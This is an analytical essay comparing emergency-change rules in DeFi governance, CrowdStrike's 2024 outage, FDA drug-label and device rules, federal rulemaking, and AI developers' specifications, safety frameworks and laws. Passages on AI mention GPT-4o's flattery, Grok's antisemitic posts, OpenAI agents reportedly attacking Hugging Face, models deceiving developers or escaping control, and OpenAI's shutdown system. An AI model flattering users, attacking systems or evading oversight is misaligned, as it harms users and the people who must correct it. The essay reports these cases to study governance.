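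Beanstalk's emergency exception had two faults. First, it put no limit on what an emergency proposal could do, so the function that could have stopped a bug could also empty the treasury. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* reproduces the start of the function's code, which checks that the proposal has been nominated and that enough time has passed. A theft can pass these procedural checks as easily as a repair. Second, Beanstalk counted votes at the moment of execution, so anyone who held two-thirds of them for a few seconds, even on loan, had complete authority.

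Compound's process would have blocked this trick. It counts only the votes each person holds when voting opens, two days after a proposal appears, so a flash loan taken out later adds none. Even if a malicious proposal won some other way, depositors could still withdraw their money during the two-day timelock. The delays that cost Compound so much in 2021 also protected it against the kind of attack that ruined Beanstalk.

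Beanstalk had a waiting period, and the malicious proposal was on a public ledger throughout. A day would have been enough for someone to read the code and raise the alarm, but evidently nobody did so in time. A notice period protects people only if someone is responsible for reading the notices and has the power to act on them.

Outside review had also failed. Omniscia, a security firm, had audited Beanstalk once, but after the theft it said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed this (Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*). If Omniscia is right, somebody changed the emergency rules without an outside review.

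### CrowdStrike: a fast channel for routine work

CrowdStrike's software monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. Its main program, the sensor, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensor small files that describe what to look for.

Until July 2024, CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor at length and then released it in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the small files went to all customers at once after an automatic check.

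On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file in a format with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to February. Every test and every earlier file had accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never read it. The new file required a specific value there, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. The automatic check had let the file through because it was also written to expect 21 values.

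This type of file had passed a stress test in March, and CrowdStrike had since released four without trouble. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the company's reasons for trusting the new files. They were weak evidence because neither the test nor those four files had used the broken part.

According to the same review, CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time it reached about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate quoted by TechTarget, which averages to roughly 109,000 a minute. Customers who had set the sensor to stay a version or two behind could also be hit, because that setting didn't cover these files.

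Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed. Someone had to delete the file from each crashed computer, by hand unless the company's technicians could automate the job (TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). For a virtual server, the instructions in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* involved detaching its disk, connecting it to another server, deleting the file there and moving the disk back. Just over 97% of sensors were online again by July 24 and about 99% by July 29 (CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024). In the meantime, airlines canceled 3,000 flights and hospitals canceled operations (PYMNTS's *Trending*).

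CrowdStrike detected the fault, decided what to do and withdrew the file in just over an hour, faster than any of the AI companies dealt with the faults described earlier. This speed made little difference because most of the harm came from changes that a rollback couldn't undo.

The file wasn't urgent. By CrowdStrike's account, it was part of regular operations and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The company was sending out 10 to 12 such updates a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. A security company has good reason to have a fast channel, since a customer who waits a day for protection against a new attack may be attacked that day. But CrowdStrike used the channel for every update of this type, including those that could have waited a few hours.

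### The safeguards CrowdStrike added

CrowdStrike's technical report describes several changes:

- From July 25, new sensor code checked that an item existed before trying to read it. CrowdStrike planned to bring this to existing sensors by August 9.
- From July 27, its build tools checked that the number of fields matched.
- It began testing every new file of this kind, instead of relying on the test of the first one.
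- It introduced a staged rollout for the files, with a period of observation after each stage and a rollback if something went wrong.
- It gave customers more control over when and where they received the files.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. The checks on the fields would have prevented this crash, but they guard only against faults of the same type. The staged rollout is more valuable because it also limits damage from mistakes nobody has anticipated. If the company had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A short first stage would have been enough, because the machines failed almost immediately.

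Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a House subcommittee that September that the company now treated the files "as code". It was still releasing 10 to 12 of them a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), so staging hadn't forced it to send fewer updates. The last customers to receive each update presumably get it somewhat later than before. That delay has a downside, since CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a sensor that stops receiving the files altogether becomes less effective over time.

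### What surveys of software teams found

These three dramatic failures can't show how approval rules work on an ordinary day. The best-known evidence on that comes from DORA, a research program now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, describes its early results, drawing on about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organizations.

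They asked how each team approved changes. Some teams needed approval from an outside manager or board for every change, some needed it only for high-risk changes, some relied on review by colleagues, and some had no approval process. They then compared the answers with four measures of performance: how long a finished change took to reach users, how often the team released changes, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of its changes failed and needed repair.

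Teams that needed outside approval for every change were slower to release and to recover from failures, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on colleagues' review, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes made no clear difference. DORA's 2019 report also found that teams with a heavy formal approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and it found no sign that the process reduced failures.

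The finding on recovery matters most for emergencies. If a board that meets on Thursdays has to approve repairs as well as new features, a fault that appears on Friday could last six days. But the surveys can't prove that approval causes slow recovery. A bank may recover slowly because its software is old and fragile, and may have set up an approval board because of past disasters. In that case, removing the board wouldn't speed up recovery and might make the bank less safe. Respondents also reported their own teams' results, choosing from broad ranges, and the researchers recruited many of them through professional networks, so the teams may not be typical.

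The failure rate also counts a misplaced button and a worldwide outage as one failure each. At 10 to 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike sends out about 4,000 a year. One disaster among them is a failure rate of 0.025%, which would be excellent in a DORA survey. Outside approval might prevent a few very large failures without these surveys detecting the benefit. The surveys are good evidence against sending every small change to an outside committee, but much weaker evidence about changes that could harm millions of people at once.

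### What carries over to AI models

An AI company's system prompts and safety classifiers resemble CrowdStrike's small files. They are quick to change and seem less serious than a new model, so staff may be tempted to test them less. The two sentences that made Claude Code worse at programming and the lines that set off Grok's antisemitic posts were changes of this kind. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that a company should base the amount of testing on how much harm a change could do and how many people it reaches, regardless of file type.

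Staged rollout transfers less well to AI models. An update that crashes computers is obvious within minutes because they stop reporting, whereas GPT-4o's flattery looked like an improvement in OpenAI's A/B test. Small trials can also miss rare faults. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a new version gives dangerous advice in one in a million. An hour's trial on 1% of the traffic would cover about 42,000 conversations and most likely include no dangerous answers, while a full release would produce about 100 a day. An emergency fix for a common, obvious fault can therefore have a very short first stage, but a fix that might have subtle side effects needs longer observation, which can continue after full release.

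AI companies can usually repair a faulty update more easily than CrowdStrike could, because a rollback on their own servers reaches every user without anyone having to visit 8.5 million machines. But a server rollback can't change weights that users have already downloaded or undo what an agent has already done on a customer's computer.

Compound's rules were also much harder to break than a company's. The program enforced the seven-day wait, and even Leshner, the project's founder, couldn't waive it. An AI company's managers can usually waive an internal rule in a meeting, and at xAI someone bypassed one. A long wait like Compound's is more likely to come from outside the company, as it did for Fable 5. Nobody can use a flash loan to gain authority inside a company, but someone could steal an employee's login or pressure the one person who holds the emergency power.

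Giving public notice of a security fix creates nearly the same danger for AI models as for other software. If a developer had to publish a new jailbreak filter for comment a week before switching it on, attackers would have that week to work out which technique it was meant to block and use it while it still worked. Notice makes more sense for a change in tone or a model's retirement, because users need time to prepare and knowing early doesn't help attackers.

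## Drug warnings and emergency regulations: exceptions written into law

Beanstalk put no limit on what an emergency proposal could do, and a thief used one to empty its treasury. Some exceptions in American law are narrower. A drug company may strengthen the warnings on a medicine before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the new text. The maker of an AI medical device can get advance approval for changes it expects to make. A federal agency that has "good cause" may issue a regulation without first asking for public comment.

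### Stronger warnings before approval

In American drug law, a "label" includes the document that tells doctors about a drug's uses, doses and risks. The FDA approves its exact wording along with the drug. To change the wording later, the company normally has to send the FDA a request called a supplement and wait for approval. It can ask for a faster review on public health grounds, but it still has to wait for approval before making the change.

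The exception goes by the name "changes being effected". The regulation, available online as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, lets a company start distributing the drug with a new label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. The company can use this route to:

- add or strengthen a warning, a precaution, a side effect or a contraindication (a situation in which patients shouldn't take the drug)
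- add or strengthen a statement about abuse, dependence or overdose
- add or strengthen a dosing instruction that makes the drug safer to use
- delete false, misleading or unsupported claims about what the drug does

All of these changes make the label more cautious. A company can't use the exception to soften a warning or advertise a new use. It also generally needs approval before changing the summary at the top of the label, the part busy doctors are most likely to read.

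The company must be responding to "newly acquired information", a condition the FDA added in 2008. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2008), a new warning also needs sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. The information can come from a new analysis of old reports, if it shows that a side effect is more common or more serious than the company had told the FDA.

The FDA still reviews the change after the company files the supplement, and can reject it. But patients have the warning during the review, so the review doesn't delay it. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a company to change a label when new safety information appears.

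### A duty to act

A company may prefer not to use the exception because a stronger warning can reduce sales. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a company that had gone too long without updating its label.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, directly into a vein, a method called "IV push". The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a saline drip almost entirely avoids this danger. The label mentioned gangrene and amputation but had no specific warning about IV push. A Vermont jury found the label inadequate and set damages at $7.4 million, which the court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

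Wyeth argued that it couldn't have followed both Vermont law, which required a better warning, and federal law, which required FDA approval for the label. The Supreme Court disagreed because the exception would have let Wyeth strengthen the warning without waiting for that approval. Wyeth had known of one such amputation since 1967, and Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 before hers. The Court held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times", even after the FDA has approved it.

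The history of Phenergan's label also shows how long ordinary review can take. Wyeth applied to revise the label in 1981, and the FDA approved the application in 1998. In 1988 the company submitted new wording about arterial injection, based on the FDA's own suggestions. Eight years later the FDA told the company to keep the existing text, without mentioning the 1988 proposal. The Vermont courts found that the proposed wording was no stronger than the old, so this delay probably wasn't what caused Levine to lose her arm. But a company that had found a serious new danger couldn't responsibly have relied on that process.

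Ten years later, in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained when a company can defend a missing warning by arguing that the FDA would have rejected it. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it wouldn't approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

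The case concerned Fosamax, a Merck drug that strengthens bones but may cause rare, serious fractures of the thigh. Evidence of these fractures grew after the drug went on sale in 1995. In 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to mention them in two parts of the label, the list of side effects and the section on precautions. The FDA agreed to the first addition but rejected the second, a longer passage about "stress fractures", and invited Merck to revise its application. Merck instead withdrew the application and used the exception to add the fractures only to the list of side effects. Patients and doctors didn't get a full warning until 2011, after the FDA ordered one.

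More than 500 patients who had suffered such fractures sued Merck. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court, which again ruled that federal law didn't block the patients' claims. Merck appealed once more and asked whether patients can sue a company that fully informed the FDA of a risk and asked to warn of it, if the FDA refused and didn't require another warning (SCOTUSblog, *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corporation v. Albrecht*). On June 16, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, which left the ruling in place for 1,046 cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*, 2025).

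A drug company's duty to warn depends on its power to do so. Federal rules dictate what generic drug makers put on their labels, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that patients can't sue them under state law for failing to warn. A court can ask why a company like Wyeth or Merck didn't warn patients, because such companies can change their labels before the FDA acts.

### Too many warnings

Warnings can also do harm. If a label lists every conceivable risk, doctors may overlook the important ones, and patients may give up a drug that would have helped them. The FDA arranges labels partly to "prevent overwarning", and it tries to keep speculative risks off them. Lawsuits encourage companies to add warnings, since an injured patient can sue over a missing one, but hardly anyone sues because a label had too many.

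Suppose a bone drug prevents 100 hip fractures among 10,000 patients and causes two thigh fractures. If a frightening new warning leads 500 of the patients to stop taking it, there will be, on average, five more hip fractures and 0.1 fewer thigh fractures, or 50 extra hip fractures for each thigh fracture avoided.

This is a serious objection to careless warnings, but it is weaker when patients have a safer way to get the same benefit. A warning against giving Phenergan by IV push would have done patients very little harm, because clinicians could give them the same drug by drip. The exception also requires evidence that the drug causes the harm, which excludes most speculative risks, and the FDA can reverse a mistake. In the example, a warning that identified for doctors the patients most at risk would do much less damage than one that alarmed everybody.

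But more text doesn't always make a label more cautious. When Merck proposed the term "stress fracture" again before the 2011 change, the FDA explained more fully why it objected. Most doctors take the phrase to mean a minor injury, and these fractures often needed surgery. A company that used the exception in good faith could therefore have added a warning that made a serious danger sound trivial. Patients would probably still have been better off with a poorly worded warning in 2008 than with none, if the FDA had corrected it soon.

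### Approval in advance

A company that makes AI software for hospitals may want to retrain the software whenever better data becomes available. If every significant update needs a new application to the FDA, patients get improvements late, and the company has a reason to save up updates and release them together. To avoid this, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's guide to the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, explains that the company can then make the changes in the plan without a separate authorization for each.

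In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.

A company might make a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners whose images look slightly different, so it submits a plan to the FDA for retraining the program on those images. Under the plan, each new version must find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, without raising more false alarms than the current version. The company can release a version that meets both conditions without asking the FDA again, but the plan doesn't allow it to release one that fails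 either. If the company wants the program to look for tumors too, it has to go back to the FDA, however well the new version performs.

The FDA does its review before anyone needs the change, and the plan makes it hard for the company to dispute later what the approval covered. The guidance also covers labeling and quality controls, and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

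Drug regulation already had something similar for manufacturing. A company can ask the FDA to approve tests and passing scores for a type of manufacturing change. If the company later makes that change, it may face a lighter reporting requirement. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a developer planned from the start.

Advance approval doesn't help much with surprises. If the stroke program starts missing strokes in patients with metal implants, and nobody thought of implants when writing the plan, the plan probably doesn't cover the repair. The maker might not need it to, because under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a fix that only returns a device to its cleared specification likely needs no new submission. An unforeseen fault is harder to deal with when the company can't repair it without changing what the device is supposed to do.

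### Regulations without notice

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, answers the important comments when it issues the final rule, and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. It can skip the proposal and comments if it finds for good cause that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

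The Interior Department used the exception in 2010 to tighten safety rules for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it the same year to correct some mailing addresses. Both uses seem reasonable, though only the first responded to an emergency.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a random sample of 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010 for *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). It estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without prior notice. A major rule is typically one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Among rules issued without notice, agencies cited good cause for 77% of major rules and 61% of others. Multiplying these shares shows that agencies used the good-cause exception for about 27% of all rules in each group.

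The auditors then looked more closely at 123 major rules that agencies had issued without notice. Agencies had claimed good cause for 92 of them, for these reasons:

| Agency's explanation | Number of the 92 rules |
|---|---|
| A legal deadline left too little time | 36 |
| Congress had already dictated the content | 31 |
| There was an emergency | 19 |
| The changes were technical | 5 |
| Other reasons | 14 |

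The numbers add up to more than 92 because agencies gave several explanations for some rules. Only about one rule in five involved a claimed emergency. The other claims could still be proper, since public comments can't change a rule whose content Congress has fixed. GAO didn't judge whether the agencies' reasons were good. An agency that starts work late can be partly to blame for its deadline pressure, but the public loses its chance to comment whether or not the agency is at fault.

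Agencies also did too little after issuing these rules. They invited comments on 77 of the 123. By June 2012, at least 18 months after the last of these rules came out, they had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule for 26 of the 77. So agencies both asked for comments and followed up on only 51 of the 123 rules, or 41%. One of the unanswered rules, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for the health insurance reforms of 2010, drew 4,627 comments.

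This neglect mattered because agencies often improved their rules when they did respond. It was also legal, because an agency must answer significant comments on a proposed rule but not comments it requests after skipping the proposal. Once an emergency rule is in force, officials have other work to do and little reason to reopen it.

GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees rulemaking for the White House, issue guidance encouraging agencies to answer such comments. The office agreed that agencies should respond but said it would consider whether guidance was needed. It preferred a "case-specific approach", according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments* (2013). GAO's web page for *Federal Rulemaking* still lists the recommendation as open.

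It's less clear whether agencies have skipped notice more often over time. In 1997 they issued 18% of major rules without it, about half the later share, but that was only 11 of 61 rules. For all rules, the 1997 share was 51%, higher than the later estimates. Congress was responsible for some of the later cases, since it had required or allowed agencies to skip notice for 38 of the 123 major rules. Agencies also differed greatly. The EPA gave notice of all 30 major rules it issued from 2003 to 2010.

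In April 2025 President Trump gave the good-cause exception a new use. He directed agencies to repeal regulations that they considered clearly unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without notice and comment where the exception allowed it. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation in force is contrary to the public interest. This reasoning doesn't require an emergency, and an agency could apply it to a rule that has been in force for decades. If a court has struck down an identical regulation, the public may have little to add. But people often disagree about what a decision means for a different regulation, and comments are most useful in those cases.

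### How courts limit good cause

An agency that claims good cause must publish a brief statement of its reasons, and people affected by the rule can challenge it in court. Courts generally read the exception narrowly. In 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule, without notice, that let manufacturers pay a penalty to sell diesel truck engines that failed its pollution standard. The rule mainly helped Navistar, whose engines were about to fall short. Its competitors sued, and in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* a federal appeals court threw the rule out that June because the only real emergency it found was Navistar's.

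Courts accept the exception more readily when lives are at stake. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require COVID-19 vaccination for staff at federally funded health facilities without first taking public comment. The health secretary had wanted the rule in place before winter. The challengers argued that the two months he took to write it undercut his claim of an emergency, but a majority found that time reasonable for a 73-page document.

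An agency may also have trouble persuading judges if it hasn't let anyone comment. In 2006 the FDA declared that its approval of a drug label overrode conflicting state law, after saying that the regulation in question would not. It hadn't given the states a chance to respond. In Wyeth's case, the Supreme Court called the declaration "inherently suspect", partly for that reason, and gave it no deference.

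These checks are incomplete. Courts review a rule only if someone with the money and legal standing to sue does so, and the rule may be in force for months before they decide. Nobody is likely to sue over a corrected address. A rule that spreads a small cost over millions of people may also go unchallenged, even if the agency had no good reason to hurry.

### Which limit has held best

The label rule restricts the direction of a change, the device plan restricts its content, and the good-cause exception mainly restricts the reason for it. The limit on direction seems to have worked best. Anyone can compare two labels and see whether a warning has become longer or disappeared, though only an expert would notice a problem with wording like "stress fracture". In 2009, neither Wyeth nor the federal government could name a case in which the FDA had taken enforcement action against a company for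 strengthening a warning under the rule.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other exceptions, because overuse of the label rule is harder to detect. Drug lawsuits come from injured patients, who complain about missing warnings, so companies could be adding too many warnings without much sign of it in court. GAO's random sample of regulations was a much better way to find overuse. Still, companies have a commercial reason not to fill their labels with unnecessary warnings, while an agency that skips public comment saves itself work. The known failures under the label rule are cases like Wyeth's, in which a company failed to act when it could have.

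The device plan is the strictest of the three on paper, because the maker and the FDA agree on the change and the test before either knows the result. It's too early to say how well this works in practice. The maker could still choose an easy test, and the FDA would have to notice that when reviewing the plan.

Good cause has been the easiest limit to interpret broadly. The agency that wants to act quickly writes its own justification, and almost any official can find a reason why a rule is urgent. Once the agency has given an acceptable reason, the exception does little to restrict what the rule contains or how long it lasts. An agency can therefore respond to a real emergency with a rule that goes well beyond it, and may never have to answer the comments that point this out. The label rule is stricter in this respect, because it doesn't let a company remove a drug warning even in a real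 emergency.

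## What company rules and AI laws require when a model is changed

An AI company generally needs no outside permission to soften a rule in its specification, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to soften a warning. A chatbot developer's own rules require most of the approvals it must get before a change. California and European Union laws mainly cover what developers must publish and how quickly they must report accidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

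### Who may change a specification

OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and records the changes in a public log on GitHub. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about every update, so anyone following the changes has to check for them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and August 18, 2026. The broad group of staff that approves the text apparently has no fixed deadline and no separate procedure for urgent edits.

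OpenAI can repair a model without editing its Model Spec. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize users in distress more reliably, and it expanded the Spec's guidance on mental health 24 days later. The need to approve changes to the text therefore doesn't delay repairs, but it doesn't necessarily delay training that in effect amends the Spec either.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. The revision came amid growing scrutiny after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The revision also lowered the authority of a related principle about side effects, which tells agents to avoid irreversible actions and disclose them. The principle had been a "root" rule, which nobody can override in a conversation.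 It is now a "user-level" rule, which a user can set aside by saying so explicitly.

On paper, that change weakens the spec. The blogger thezvi regretted it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but also relayed Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference because users could already authorize such actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the same revision added clearer guidance on authorization and an explicit section on supporting human oversight and correction. Outsiders could debate the change because OpenAI had logged it.

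A log entry can also make a change sound smaller than it is. OpenAI described part of the October revision as deleting style guidance. According to thezvi's comparison of the two texts, the deleted text included passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which he didn't consider matters of style.

OpenAI sometimes asks the public what the Spec should require, but it has no duty to do so before amending it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

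Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said it expected to revise it, but it doesn't appear to have published a rule on who must approve a revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to keep central logs of the company's AI development and use AI to search them for training that is "out of line with the public Constitution". Such a search could catch an employee who secretly trained Claude to behave differently, but not someone who had the authority to rewrite the constitution and did so before the training.

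### Who may change a safety framework

A safety framework is narrower than a specification. It sets out how a company will manage the most serious dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and what safeguards the model needs.

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This is the strictest amendment rule either company has published, and it includes no expedited process.

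Anthropic still amends the policy often. After completely rewriting it on February 24, 2026, the company issued four revisions in 134 days, the last on July 8. The officer can also make "judgment calls" about what the policy means without going to the board. If Anthropic temporarily departs from its usual safeguards, it must discuss noteworthy cases in its next Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of its models. These provisions give the company some room to act in an emergency and explain itself later.

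The approval rule hasn't stopped Anthropic from weakening the policy. On May 14, 2025, the company changed a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying that standard for the first time. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers it had in mind would more likely come from many users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but it looks bad that the company narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

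A company's practice can also change before its written policy does. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of the policy's history in October 2024 that it had replaced some of the tests the policy specified, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. The revised policy cleared up the ambiguities and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

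OpenAI has two such documents. A committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the older one, the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations on safeguards and release, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same two steps. The original version, from December 2023, allowed a shorter review, but still required one, when a severe risk developed quickly. Staff could ask the group to handle a report urgently, and its chair would coordinate an immediate response with the leadership.

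The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several senior officers, including the general counsel and the heads of safety and security, may propose changes to it, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. The framework includes no requirement that either body approve a change before it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of making them, so a changed rule could be in force for a month before the public hears of it.

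### New rules after the summer of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It doesn't seem to have released the new version yet, but in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several new rules. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also asks for written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and for stronger evidence of good behavior during training. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

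OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so neither body necessarily sees every decision.

Stopping a model is now much faster than moving forward with it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes Control Room, a system that can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own shutdown procedure. According to the same article, OpenAI's training halt that September lasted 11 days.

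A rollback shouldn't need a new stage review, since the old version has already been through one. A newly trained repair may need one, which would delay its release, but OpenAI could restore the earlier version and wait safely.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

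The law also requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It doesn't say how large a modification has to be, so the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change qualifies. No official has to approve the report.

The developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It can correct the model before making either report.

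The law covers a narrow range of events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents include harm from such a risk, deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images probably wouldn't have qualified.

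New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules on substantial modification are part of the high-risk rules. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, and they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

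Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after their release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications, an exemption much like the FDA's change plans.

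Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants for office jobs, and its original assessment covers monthly retraining on new applications within set accuracy limits. Those updates need no new assessment. If the company starts using the program to decide whom to dismiss, it needs a new assessment because the purpose has changed, even if the code hasn't. If an update makes the program unfair to older applicants, restoring last month's version probably isn't a substantial modification, because the assessment already covers that version.

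Even under this rule, a company seldom has to wait for an official, because providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products may do the assessment themselves.

Under the Act, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall the system. It must also inform the businesses using the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline for reporting is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

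Since August 2, 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details, including deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Developers must report even a single death if it is sufficiently linked to the model, whereas California's law covers a single death only in narrower cases, such as one caused by loss of control of the model.

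The code also asks developers to keep each model's safety report up to date. If a deliberate change undermines the reasons for thinking the model safe, the developer should finish a new assessment before releasing the change. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't treat an update as necessary if, among other things, the model is similarly safe or safer, which should exempt most rollbacks.

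### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who decides | Before or after the change | Deadline | Emergency provision | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Broad group of staff | Approval before the text changes | None published | None published | Amendments |
| Claude's constitution | No approver published | No published rule | None published | None published | Amendments |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Board, consulting the trust | Approval before, with publication | Day it takes effect | None in the clause on changes | Amendments to the policy |
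| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leadership, advised by a safety group | Approval before | None published | Urgent review in the 2023 version | Amendments to the framework |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department runs the process, two boards oversee it | Publication after | 30 days | None stated | Material amendments to the framework |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | Review before a model advances | None published | Research models can be stopped in 35 seconds | New models, perhaps retrained fixes |
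| SB 53: changed framework | Developer | Publication after | 30 days | None | Material amendments to the framework |
| SB 53: substantially modified model | Developer | Publication before or at release | Day of release | None | Either kind, if large enough |
| SB 53: critical incident | Developer reports to the state | Report after | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | The 24-hour rule | Incidents, whatever the repair |
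| RAISE Act: incident (from 2027) | Developer reports to the state | Report after | 72 hours | None needed for a repair | Incidents, whatever the repair |
| EU: substantial modification (from December 2027) | Usually the provider itself | New assessment before | None | Exempts changes planned in advance | Mainly amendments |
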